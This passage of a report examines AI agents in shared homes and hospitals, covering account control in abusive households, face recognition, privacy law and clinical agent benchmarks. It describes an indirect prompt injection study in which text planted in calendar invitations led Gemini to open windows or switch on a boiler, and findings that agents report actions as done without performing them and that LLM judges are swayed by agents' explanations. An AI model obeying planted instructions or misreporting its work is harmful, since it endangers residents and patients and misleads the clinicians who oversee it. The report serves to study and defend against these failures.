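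Language-model agents make such records much easier to use. Constantin describes an early use of Google's connection for outside agents, in which a parent asks what the children did when they got home and receives the video clips. A controlling partner could ask the same question about a spouse without looking through hours of footage.

Sharing the account equally is only a partial remedy. If both partners are Admins, each can remove the other, and whoever acts first keeps control. If the victim is only a Member, they can't remove an abuser who has moved out and can still access the devices from a phone. A victim with Admin access can remove the abuser, but Google notifies people when they are removed, which could alert the abuser at a dangerous moment. Removing someone can also permanently delete video from devices they had transferred from an older Nest account, and that video might have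 been evidence.

When someone leaves a home in the app, the other users lose access to the thermostats, alarms, locks and cameras that person set up.

A rule that helps only the victim is difficult to design because the platform cannot reliably tell which account belongs to the victim. Requiring both partners' consent to remove an Admin would prevent an abuser from shutting out a victim, but it would also prevent the victim from shutting out the abuser. A separate support process with trained staff could consider the circumstances, although it would be slower than pressing a button. Manual switches and thermostat dials would at least leave both people some control in the meantime.

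These permissions show what a controlling partner could do with a shared home, but not how often it happens. Asking the account holder to approve sensitive actions is a weak safeguard here because the account holder may be the one who wants them.

### Instructions from outside the home

Instructions can also come from people with no access to the home. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the email together as text and may fail to distinguish them. A related problem arises when a hospital agent reads an altered clinical document.

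Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that text planted in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents could be used to attack Gemini assistants already in public use. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, testing only their own accounts. In three of them, the planted text led the assistant to open the windows, switch on the boiler, or turn lights on or off in a home. The user had only asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

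To rate the risk, the researchers adapted a standard for cybersecurity in cars. They scored the impact of each attack on safety, privacy, money and daily life, and used the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment and skill an attacker would need. They rated opening the windows as critical, and the boiler and the lights as high. They report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, although their list of ratings shows ten of 14, or 71%.

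The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. According to Google's statement in the paper, by June it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google said it had tested these defences extensively, but the statement gives no success rates.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much a set of defences would help. Their list differed from Google's and included keeping the agents' information separate and limiting how many tools one request can set off. They lowered the risk rating for opening the windows from critical to medium with these defences in place. They did not repeat the attacks, so the new rating rests on their judgement of how hard an attack would become. Their six likelihood scores after the defences are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just below 1.2,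 where "unlikely" ends. If an attacker needed slightly less skill than they assumed, and that score rose from 1 to 2, the average would be 1.33, which would make the attack "moderately likely" and the risk from the windows high.

The study describes Gemini in early 2025, before Google's fixes and the launch of Gemini for Home. It proves that planted text could make Gemini move objects in a real home, but it doesn't show how likely this is in late 2026.

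Some work from 2026 suggests that the model itself is still a weak place to put the defence. Laddha and colleagues gave agents conflicting instructions from sources including the user, tool results and saved memory, and the agents almost never pointed out a conflict. These were ordinary contradictions, not attacks, but an assistant that behaved the same way would seldom warn its user that an email contained conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues tried writing the access policy into the prompt and filtering requests outside the model, and the benefits varied enough that they warn against assuming either is sufficient. They favour checks on authority that run outside the model, and cite CaMeL, a 2025 design that also checks where information may flow.

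Google's confirmations are useful because they involve a person in the decision, but in a shared home the assistant has to ask the right person. If planted text leads the assistant to ask whether it should open the windows, and a seven-year-old says "yes", the confirmation provides very little protection.

### Which agent acted, and for whom?

After the windows open, the household will want to know whether Gemini, an outside agent or an old automation opened them. MCP, the standard that connects outside agents to a home, is not enough by itself to identify which one did. According to Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*, many experts have criticised MCP because it does not enforce authentication, a check on who is connecting.

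Google adds its own check through OAuth, a common way to let one program use an account on another service without giving it the password. Tom's Guide notes that an agent can't connect until the user explicitly permits it. Constantin found the setup demanding because the user has to create a project in Google's developer system and configure a consent screen and credentials. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, so the agent may help set up its own access.

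This kind of permission links an agent to an account, but several people may use the same agent. If Anna connects Claude to the home and Ben uses her tablet to ask it for something, the platform could easily attribute the request to Anna. Home Assistant lets its users choose which devices an outside agent can reach, as Shivam explains, whereas Google sets the limits for everyone. Home Assistant's approach gives a household more control over the agent, but neither approach identifies the resident giving the orders.

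A fuller record would name the person who granted the authority, the agent that holds it, and its limits. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, gives an example for a shopping agent. It can place orders but can't use the shop's administrative functions, it can act only between 8:00 and 20:00, and its permission expires after three months. A similar record for an agent used by Ruth's carer might look like this:

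| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Ruth |
| Held by | The care company's agent |
| Allowed | Check whether the front door is open; turn on the hall light |
| Denied | Lock or unlock the door; view the cameras |
| Hours | 08:00 to 20:00 |
| Expires | After three months |
| Passing on to other agents | Not allowed |
| Cancellation | By Ruth, at any time |

In Kroehl's system, anything the record doesn't allow is forbidden, and a denial overrides a permission. If the record lets an agent pass on its authority, the next agent can receive at most the same powers. A digital signature makes later changes to the record detectable. Someone reading the log could then see that the care company's agent turned on the hall light at 8:05 under a permission from Ruth. The record would also limit the harm from planted text, because the agent would have no authority to unlock the door even if an email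 led it to try.

Kroehl works for MolTrust, the company behind the system, and his evidence comes from online commerce. The system only issues a signed verdict that an action is outside the agent's authority, and the platform still has to stop the action.

A signature also would not show that the person who granted the authority had the right to grant it. An abusive Admin could sign a valid record that lets an agent report every time a partner leaves the house. If Ruth's daughter had signed the carer's record instead of Ruth, the platform could confirm her signature but would need other evidence that she was entitled to decide for her mother.

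## What does the agent record about the people around it?

A household agent senses everyone in the home, including people who have no authority over the agent. In the earlier heating example, the agent needed a sensor under the mattress to turn off the heating safely. The same sensor also records when the occupant goes to bed, how often they get up at night and whether they slept at home.

Designers can also choose not to collect the information. Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2025), in *MuRAL*, put 23 sensors in a test apartment but none inside the bedrooms, to protect privacy. Sensors on the bedroom doors showed only when someone went in or out, so an agent in that apartment couldn't tell whether a person in a bedroom was asleep or had collapsed.

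### From a camera image to an automation

Suppose a cleaner called Maria arrives at 9:10 with two bags, and the family has saved her face in Google's app. An older camera would have logged "person detected, 9:10". The table shows how Google's current features handle the same event.

| Step | What the system produces | What it adds to the old log |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A video clip, with sound if the microphone is on | Her face, clothes and bags |
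| Description | "Maria carries two bags into the house" | Her name and what she did, in searchable words |
| Storage | The event alongside those of other days | Her usual hours, and any day she was late |
| Query | An answer to "when did Maria come last week?" | The pattern, without anyone watching a video |
| Automation | A rule that runs when Maria leaves | A message to her employer each time she goes |

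Gemini for Home's camera descriptions can mention sounds, including screaming, crying and breaking glass, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. The camera captures sound only after it detects something such as movement or a person, and the feature does not describe speech. The app also summarizes the day every evening. Only adult Admins can use these features, and Google's most expensive plan lets them search 60 days of video.

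If Maria arrives with a colleague, the description leaves out both names, which Google lists as a known issue. The omission gives Maria little privacy, because searching for her name still returns every event in which the camera detected her face.

Google's examples of automation triggers include a named person doing yard work. But the company warns that these triggers may take a minute or so and that nobody should rely on them for safety or security. This weakens the safety argument for describing everyone who passes the camera, since bystanders lose privacy for a benefit that Google doesn't promise.

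### What the companies keep

Google's cameras also use body size and clothing colour to recognise people whose faces are hidden, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. Newer Nest cameras store this information in their own memory, while older ones store it in the cloud. Household members, except young children, can open the library of faces. Deleting someone's profile also erases the snapshots the camera used to recognise them.

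Ring, Amazon's camera company, stores its face profiles in the cloud. Its recognition feature is off by default, and only the account owner can manage it. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, Ring automatically deletes an unnamed face if the camera does not recognise it again within 30 days, and the whole library after 180 days in which the cameras recognise nobody. Blink, Amazon's other camera brand, gives the same limits in its *AI Feature*.

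These rules protect a one-time visitor much better than a regular one. A postal worker who comes every week never reaches the 30-day limit. The named profile of a nanny who left two years ago can stay in the library as long as the cameras keep recognising the family. The owner can delete her profile, but if she visits again, Ring adds her as a new face.

Google keeps conversations with the assistant for longer, 18 months by default, if Voice Match and a setting called Home History are on, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Users can delete the conversations, turn off Home History, or change the period to three or 36 months. While Home History is on, Google also uses the conversations to train its AI models.

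Google has stricter consent rules for other companies' security devices than for its own face recognition. If another company's device connects to Google's platform through the cloud, that company may not log who is at the door without the person's express consent. For its own face recognition, Google tells the camera's owner to check local law and get permission if the law requires it. Google also forbids developers to train AI on data from the platform.

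### What a model can infer without a camera

A language model can combine readings from door contacts, motion sensors and smart plugs into an account of what people did, even though these devices seem much less intrusive than cameras. Chen and colleagues tested this with 18 volunteers, who played families or roommates in 21 sessions of about an hour, usually three at a time. GPT-4o received the sensor events in blocks of ten, with a description of each sensor, and had to identify who had caused each event and what they were doing.

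The model named the right person for 70% of events. It scored 0.56 out of 1 for describing the action and 0.42 for choosing among 27 activity labels, such as "washing dishes". The researchers scored identity within short stretches of each session, so confusing two people between one stretch and the next lowered the model's score only a little. Following one person through a whole day would be harder. The apartment also made the task easier than it would be in many homes, because each sensor covered its own area.

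*ChatAnalysis revisited* reports similarly mixed results on recordings from other sensor-equipped homes. GPT-4 identified daily and unusual activities with some accuracy but struggled with routines, and the newer GPT-4o did worse. All of these models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model could infer. The earlier *ChatAnalysis* study points out that reading such logs used to require skill in statistics and programming. Now a landlord or a jealous partner can upload the file and ask a model about it, which matters even if the model's accuracy is mediocre.

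Wrong inferences can harm people too. In one case from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025), the model reported "kitchen activity" when a resident was working, because it gave too much weight to the kitchen motion sensors. If an employer asked what a live-in carer had been doing, the same mistake could make her appear to have neglected her job.

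Text descriptions of camera events may reveal more than any single clip. *Beyond Memorization* found that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. Those people wrote about themselves, so the figure doesn't apply to descriptions of porch camera footage. But a model could make similar guesses from a few weeks of entries about when someone leaves, what they carry and who visits.

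### People who cannot easily avoid the sensors

Face recognition usually affects other people besides the person who switches it on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has pointed out that Ring must scan everyone who approaches to check whether they match a saved face, as Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports. An opt-out is also hard to offer, because to leave a visitor out of its future records, a camera would have to recognise them, which means storing a template of their face.

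A dinner guest can ask about cameras beforehand and decide not to come, but a courier has to deliver the parcel. Ring's better cameras recognise faces from up to four metres away, so they may scan a courier before he or she is close enough to read a small notice beside the doorbell.

A nanny can read a consent form, but she may lose her job if she refuses to sign it. The family could give her a real choice by switching off face recognition during her hours. A Nest camera would still report that a person was there, but not who it was.

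Hospital patients are often too ill or too dependent on the staff to refuse recording freely. Even if one patient agrees to a microphone by the bed, it may pick up the patient in the next bed and that patient's visitors. A passenger in someone else's car may not know what the cabin records, and the only way to refuse might be to get out. In both settings, a signature is weak evidence of agreement. Limiting what the system collects would protect people better, because it works even when they can't refuse.

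### Household use and biometric data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", but this does not cover every camera on a home. In *Ryneš*, a 2014 case under the GDPR's predecessor, a man had put a camera on his house after attacks that broke his windows. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was not purely household activity, although it accepted that the man's interest in protecting his family could count in his favour.

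A doorbell camera that films the street is likely to fall under the GDPR, while a kitchen camera that films only the family probably doesn't. The case is less clear if the kitchen camera also films a nanny, because the family is her employer. The GDPR's household exemption never covers companies that provide the means of processing, such as Google, even when it covers their customers.

The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as biometric data, but a face template that software uses to pick out Maria does. A description like "person leaving package on porch" falls under the GDPR's less strict general rules if someone could work out who the person was. Google offers these descriptions in 11 EU countries.

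### Lawsuits in the United States

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is an unusually strong state law on face recognition. It requires informed consent and lets individuals sue for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Neither Ring nor Google offers face recognition in Illinois, according to Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026).

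Even under BIPA, bystanders can find it harder than users to sue as a group. Biometric Update's *Amazon Photos biometric privacy lawsuit certified as class action* reports that a judge certified a class of Amazon Photos users but refused to certify one for people who appeared in other people's photographs. Someone filmed on a neighbour's doorstep is in much the same position as the people in those photographs.

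Elsewhere, bystanders are suing under older laws on consumer protection and intrusion. Charles Sigwalt, who says he visited homes where Ring's face recognition was on, sued Amazon in June 2026. Amazon replied that he and the other plaintiffs had not plausibly shown that Ring collected their biometric data, and that state lawmakers had not created the right they claimed. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, the judge had not yet ruled, and Amazon had until 30 November to file its final reply.

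Amazon's first argument points to a difficulty for bystanders, who usually can't find out whether a feature was on when they walked past. In 2022, another judge in the same federal district let a BIPA case against Ring proceed, noting that Ring alone might hold some of the necessary information. That reasoning could help Sigwalt, although he can't rely on BIPA.

Three similar suits against Google are now one case, *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*). On 1 December, Google asked the court to dismiss it (Konnath, 2026, *Google Says Nest Cam Face Detection Action Must Be Tossed*).

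Legal claims over audio recordings rely partly on wiretap laws, which restrict the interception of private conversations. In October 2026 a court approved a $68 million settlement over allegations that Google Assistant had recorded people who had not said "Hey Google". National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT'LL BE 68 MILLION!* reports that the settlement also covered members of users' households. The parties estimated that people recorded this way would receive $2 to $10 each, and buyers of Google's devices $18 to $56. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the recordings broke the law.

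Users face a different obstacle because they may have agreed to the recording. A judge dismissed a voiceprint claim against Meta because the plaintiff had accepted terms that mentioned using voice recordings to identify people, according to Biometric Update's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*. A courier has never accepted Ring's terms, so a defence based on consent should be weaker against him, but he has far less evidence of what Ring recorded.

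### Ways to collect less

Keeping data inside the home protects people from a breach of the company's servers and from some of the company's own uses of the data, but it doesn't stop a controlling partner who can open the app from viewing the data. It can also make some features unavailable. For example, Ring's face recognition doesn't work with end-to-end encryption, which prevents Ring from viewing the video, or with Ring Edge, its system for storing video at home.

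Running the language model at home also reduces accuracy. In SMH-Bench, Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough for many home computers, failed about three times as often as Gemini-3.1-Pro, which runs on Google's servers. That might be acceptable for lamps, where the user can see the mistake and try again, but it is much less acceptable for a rule that controls a heater overnight.

Deleting sensor readings sooner reduces safety very little, because old readings are nearly useless for deciding what to do now. If people kept coming and going at the hourly rates in the heating example, the agent's estimated probability that the bedroom was occupied would drift from 0.013 to 0.329 after twelve hours without new readings. An agent that had never read either sensor would settle at 0.333. Learning the household's usual pattern requires some history, but the agent could keep one occupancy rate for each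 hour of the day and delete the individual readings.

With short retention, a household mostly loses the ability to review past events. Under a seven-day limit, parents couldn't check whether the nanny arrived on time three weeks ago, and someone whose home was burgled during a long holiday might return to find no footage. A household could preserve footage of the burglary by saving a clip when an alarm goes off and letting the rest expire.

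Replacing images with descriptions removes faces and the look of the room, but it also discards any detail the model leaves out. A description of Maria carrying in two bags might not mention a pan on a lit stove that she walked past. In the household safety tests, models often missed hazards while doing another task, so a description written to announce a visitor is likely to have similar gaps. Deleting the image also removes the best way to correct a mistake. If the model writes that Maria left at 10:40 when it was her colleague who left, she has no picture to show her employer.

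## What happens when an agent acts in a hospital?

An agent in a hospital can read and summarise a patient's record, draft an order for a clinician to approve, place an order or send a message itself, or control something physical, such as a delivery robot, a piece of equipment or the sensors in a room. A doctor who reads a wrong summary or draft has a chance to correct it. If the agent places a drug order itself, the first person to see it may be the nurse who gives the drug.

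Hospitals already use agents to read and summarise. A university hospital in Brussels has offered one to its physicians, nurses and students since May 2025. Agents also draft decisions for people to approve, though the example with published results comes from outside hospitals. In Utah, Doctronic's software recommends whether to renew a prescription, and a clinician decides. Agents that place orders without approval are mostly a research subject. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 223 studies and found that most were still in benchmarks and controlled tests. Some hospitals use mobile robots, but researchers have described the robots' hazards more fully than they have measured them.

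### The patient and the record

For a hospital agent, the patient record is the state model. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on doctors' work, describes the agent's task as a POMDP, like the one for the heated bedroom. The hidden state is the full contents of the record, and the agent sees only what its searches return. Placing an order adds an entry to the record in a completely predictable way.

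In *PhysicianBench*, patients do not get sicker while the agent reads their records, as they can on a real ward. There, the agent may not have read everything in the record, and the record may be wrong or out of date. Searching the record further helps only with the first problem.

Late entries are one cause of a mismatch. In the Brussels hospital, the assistant told a doctor that the team was considering palliative care for a patient. The doctor reported this as a hallucination because the notes didn't mention it, but added that it was true. The team had discussed it but not yet written it down. Unsourced statements are a problem even when they are true, because the next one may be false and look the same.

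Copied notes cause the opposite error. A doctor who starts today's note from yesterday's text may leave in a sentence that no longer applies, and that sentence now carries today's date. The Brussels assistant receives each document's signature date, which helps it set aside old notes but would make a copied sentence look new.

Medication lists become inaccurate when someone stops a drug and the change doesn't reach every record. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a drug that a doctor discontinued at a recent visit can still be listed as active in dispensing data. An agent can also misread a correct list. In *PhysicianBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug, though the record listed one.

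### A normal potassium result

The patient's condition may also have changed since the last measurement. For example, blood potassium can change within hours in someone who is seriously ill, and too much or too little can disturb the heartbeat. The normal range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The patient below is invented.

| Time | Potassium (mEq/L) | In the record? |
|---|---|---|
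| 18:00 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 00:00 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 06:00 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 12:00 | 5.4 | No, because nobody has taken a sample |

At 18:00 the patient's potassium was low, so the doctor ordered a dose. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on simulated records, uses a dosing rule of 10 mEq for every 0.1 below 3.5. For a reading of 3.2, that gives 30 mEq. Overnight the patient's kidneys began to fail, so they no longer clear excess potassium.

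At noon the doctor asks the agent to repeat yesterday's potassium dose unless the latest result is high. The agent finds a result of 4.6, which is normal, and drafts an order for another 30 mEq. The doctor sees a normal result and a familiar dose, and signs the order. The agent has read the record correctly and followed the instruction, but the patient's actual potassium level is already too high, and the dose will raise it further.

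Checking the age of the result could prevent this, if someone has chosen the right limit. One *MedAgentBench* task is to find the latest magnesium level, using only results from the last 24 hours. Its potassium task uses the "most recent" level, with no age limit. A check with a 24-hour limit would accept the six-hour-old potassium result, while one with a four-hour limit would hold the draft and suggest a new blood test. But four hours would be far too short for a healthy person whose potassium hasn't changed in months. The limit has to depend on the drug and on how quickly the patient's condition is changing.

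The check also has to measure a result's age from when the blood was drawn. If the laboratory reported the 06:00 sample at 08:30, a check that counted from the report time would calculate an age of three and a half hours at noon and accept the result under a four-hour limit, although the blood was drawn six hours earlier. *MedAgentBench* stores both times for each test, so an agent there could use either.

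Checking the trend would catch the error without any age limit. The level rose by 0.7 in each of the last two six-hour periods. A straight line through those results gives 5.3 at noon, above the normal range even before the new dose. The check needs at least two earlier results, and it would miss a sudden change that began after the last result.

Checking the source means finding out where the potassium value of 4.6 came from. If the agent had taken it from a doctor's note instead of the laboratory system, the value could be much older than the note. Damage to a blood sample during handling can also falsely raise the potassium reading, so a patient with a "normal" result may actually have low potassium. The source check would find nothing wrong with the 4.6, because the 06:00 result was genuine.

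Even without blocking anything, the software could show the doctor "4.6 at 06:00, up from 3.2 at 18:00" instead of "4.6, normal". This simple change would give the doctor the two facts that matter, the time of the latest reading and the rise since 18:00.

### The assistant in Brussels

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the Brussels assistant, which runs Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on the hospital's own server. Doctors open the assistant inside the record system. For each question, software gives the model the patient's allergies, conditions and medications, with the date each was recorded. It then adds as many as 20 clinical documents, stopping at 50,000 characters, or about 8,000 words. A patient with a long history will have more than that, so the model may not receive a note relevant to the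 question.

In the pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties had access to the assistant for a month and held 482 conversations with it. Eighteen used it daily, and five gave up after trying it. Roughly 30% of the conversations began with a request for a summary, 29% with a search for a particular fact, 25% with a question about diagnosis and 15% with a request to draft part of a note. One doctor asked it to explain a patient's falling oxygen level, and it suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

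The doctors could rate each answer, and they rated 47 out of 815, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Six of the negative ratings were for omissions, the most common reason. One doctor noticed that the assistant could see imaging reports but not pathology reports. The hospital had not correctly indexed the pathology reports in FHIR, the standard format that programs use to read and write health records. Other doctors reported that the assistant had confused preventive doses of blood thinners with treatment doses, made a mistake about a patient's chemotherapy, or answered in Spanish.

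The ratings also understate the errors, because some doctors gave an answer a thumbs-up and then described a mistake in it. In one such case, a letter described an operation on two different muscles of the right eye, but the assistant reported that both procedures had been on the same muscle.

These figures don't give an error rate, because the share of unsatisfactory answers was below 3% if every unrated answer was satisfactory, but 47% if the unrated answers were like the rated ones. Griot and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes or time saved, since they wanted to find out whether doctors would use the system.

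Ratings became even scarcer once the whole hospital had access. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations and left 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of the answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't rely on voluntary feedback to supervise such a system, and suggest checking a sample of conversations or using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

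### Tests of agents that place orders

*MedAgentBench* was an early test of agents that write to patient records as well as read them. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, such as finding a laboratory result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral. The agent works with the records of 100 real patients, with identifying details removed, and must finish each task within eight rounds of requests.

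Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed the most tasks, 69.7%, but it answered 85.3% of the questions correctly and carried out only 54.0% of the actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on actions (71.3%) than on questions (52.7%), so a hospital couldn't assume that a model that reads records well will also write good orders. These models are now old, and their scores are mainly a starting point for comparison.

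*MedAgentBench* never saves the agent's orders. The agent receives a success message if an order's format is readable, and a set of rules then checks the contents. A second version made the tasks harder, and *GRASP* (2026) lists multi-step decisions, orders that must fit together, and safety protocols among the additions. The agent also gained calculation tools and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure, according to *Medmarks* (2026).

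*PhysicianBench* is closer to a doctor's work. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice, and each task takes 27 tool calls on average. The software saves the agent's orders in the patient's record and checks at the end whether they are there. To complete a task, the agent must pass all six or seven of its checkpoints.

GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. If checkpoints were independent, GPT-5.5's result would mean passing about 89% of them, so an agent can get most steps right and still fail more than half its tasks. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached a plainly wrong conclusion but often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

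GPT-5.5 attempted every task three times and succeeded all three times on 28% of them. If its chance of success were 46.3% on every run of every task, that figure would be about 10%. The model is therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others, which could help a hospital decide what to delegate, though 28% is still a small part of the work.

When an agent failed to act correctly, it had most often written the right action in its note without creating the order. A person who reads that note will believe the patient is getting the drug. A home assistant makes the same error when it answers "done" and nothing has happened, but the error is harder to notice in a hospital because a missing drug may have no visible effect for days.

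Agents can also be misled by altered guidelines, as Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, found.

### Using other models to check the work

If doctors rate fewer than 1% of answers, a second model could in principle check the rest. Ghafouri (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* by taking 193 correct runs of *MedAgentBench* tasks and making 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

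The main measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of correct runs that it flags. A judge that flags 80% of faulty runs and 5% of correct ones scores 0.75, and a judge that flags everything scores zero.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about zero on faults that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They scored 0.75 when they saw the whole run, including what the record had returned. Reading the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall score, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. A plausible explanation from the agent may persuade a model, as it can persuade a person.

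The table shows the percentage of faults caught by each of three methods. The grader is *MedAgentBench*'s own scoring program. The rule checker is a program that tests, for example, whether the agent looked up a laboratory result before placing an order that depends on it.

| Planted fault | Grader | Rule checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0 | 100 | 95 |
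| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Value misreported | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| All eight types | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because the order was still correct. It gives full marks to an agent that guesses correctly, but skipping checks would eventually hurt a real patient. The grader did well on everything else because it has the right answers, which no hospital has for a new patient.

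The rule checker and the judges together caught 97% of the faults without access to the answers. That is encouraging, but the test favoured the checker. Only runs that passed the checker counted as correct, so it could not raise a false alarm on a correct run. Ghafouri also wrote the faults and the rules, and real mistakes may not resemble those faults or break those rules.

MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, was a worse judge than the ordinary model of the same size and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Some judges also approved runs in which they had detected a problem. In nine of the 40 approvals reviewed, the judge's explanation described a contradiction between the agent's value and the record.

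False alarms would be a practical problem. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the warnings from the strongest judge would be correct. Clinicians who find that three out of four warnings are wrong may stop reading them.

### Do clinicians catch wrong drafts?

Most plans for hospital agents rely on a clinician to approve what the agent drafts. Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals, which began in January 2026, provides some data on how often clinicians disagree with the AI. In the first phase, a licensed clinician must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although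 the state has started an independent review.

The physicians rejected 9% of the recommendations, so they were not approving everything, but an agreement rate can't show how many bad recommendations they let through. Suppose they never rejected a good recommendation. They would reject 9% of the total if 9% were wrong and they caught them all, if 12% were wrong and they caught three-quarters, or if 30% were wrong and they caught three in ten.

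To tell these cases apart, someone has to know in advance which drafts are wrong. Ghafouri's method would work for people as well as models. Researchers could plant faults in some draft orders, mix those orders with correct ones, and count how many of each a doctor signs during a normal shift. The potassium order would be a hard test, because everything the doctor can see on the screen is true.

The Brussels ratings also leave the question open, because they show that doctors noticed some errors, including subtle ones, but not how many they missed. The doctors were also volunteers trying out a new tool, and may have read its answers more carefully than they would after a year of using it.

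### Renewing prescriptions without the full record

Utah's pilot could go further than the Brussels assistant, because Doctronic's system is eventually meant to renew prescriptions by itself. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if the company keeps to a contract. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. At the start, physicians will review renewals for 250 patients, according to the same paper. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

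After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with the supervising clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state had left most measurements of benefit for later phases, so it did not yet have solid evidence of benefit.

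The system mainly sees which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled. A full medical record could also show a failing kidney, a recent pregnancy or a reaction to the drug. In May, the state's AI office decided not to make access to the record compulsory. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and write down why anyone refuses.

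There are good reasons for this choice. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular family doctor, and some of them have no useful record to share. People who can't renew a prescription may stop taking the drug, which has its own dangers. Pharmacists in most US states can already give an emergency refill without seeing the full record. The office admits the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know them.

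The office's main safety argument is weaker. The office says the full record would add little because the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum asks for laboratory results before the release of three drugs on the list, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and a related drug, clopidogrel. It also asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list that can disturb potassium levels. For patients who take these drugs, the agent would face the potassium problem with less information than a hospital agent has.

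The state's medical licensing officials said the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The AI office later proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

### Robots and sensors in the ward

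An order in a record usually reaches a patient through a person, but a robot can reach the patient directly. Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat (2025), in *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots*, give the example of a delivery robot that keeps moving through a crowded corridor with an incomplete sensor view and misjudges its distance from a patient. They argue that current methods often make robots overconfident because the software has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

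Instructions are also harder to interpret on a ward. A patient who is in pain or drowsy from medication may say only part of what they mean. Lisondra and colleagues imagine a patient asking a robot to put the food tray on the bed. If the robot doesn't detect that someone is lying there, it may put a hot meal on the patient. Hypothetical examples like this help a hospital decide what to test, but they can't show how often a robot would fail.

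Room sensors would give an agent more recent information than the patient's record, but they don't measure the same things, and they would somewhat reduce the privacy of patients and visitors. Suppose a pressure sensor shows that a bed is empty at 3 a.m. The patient may be in the bathroom, in the scanner or on the floor. If the agent finds a scan booked for that night and cancels the alert, a patient who has fallen could wait hours for help. If the agent only adds the scan booking to the alert, a nurse can still go and check.

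People have even less time to correct an agent's mistake when it operates equipment such as an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein. Neither *MedAgentBench* nor *PhysicianBench* includes equipment, so a good score on either is no evidence that an agent can operate a pump safely.

### When hospital software is a medical device

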